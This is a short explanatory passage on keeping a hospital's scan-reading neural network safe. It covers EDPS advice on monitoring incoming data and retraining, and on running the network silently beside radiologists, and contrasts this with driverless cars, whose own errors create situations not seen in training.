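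The EDPS also recommends monitoring the incoming data for changes, which can give an earlier warning because it doesn't require knowing who was sick. This would probably reveal a new scanner within days, but not a change in what the same kind of shadow indicates. The EDPS recommends regular retraining too, which may repair the network, but the retrained version needs testing again.

If the hospital can wait, its best option is to run the network silently while radiologists make every decision, so that the network's first mistakes harm no one. This test works because the network's answers don't change the scans it receives. But a slightly wrong turn by a driverless car puts it in a position that a human driver would never have reached, so a program that only watches human drivers will not encounter such positions until it starts to drive.
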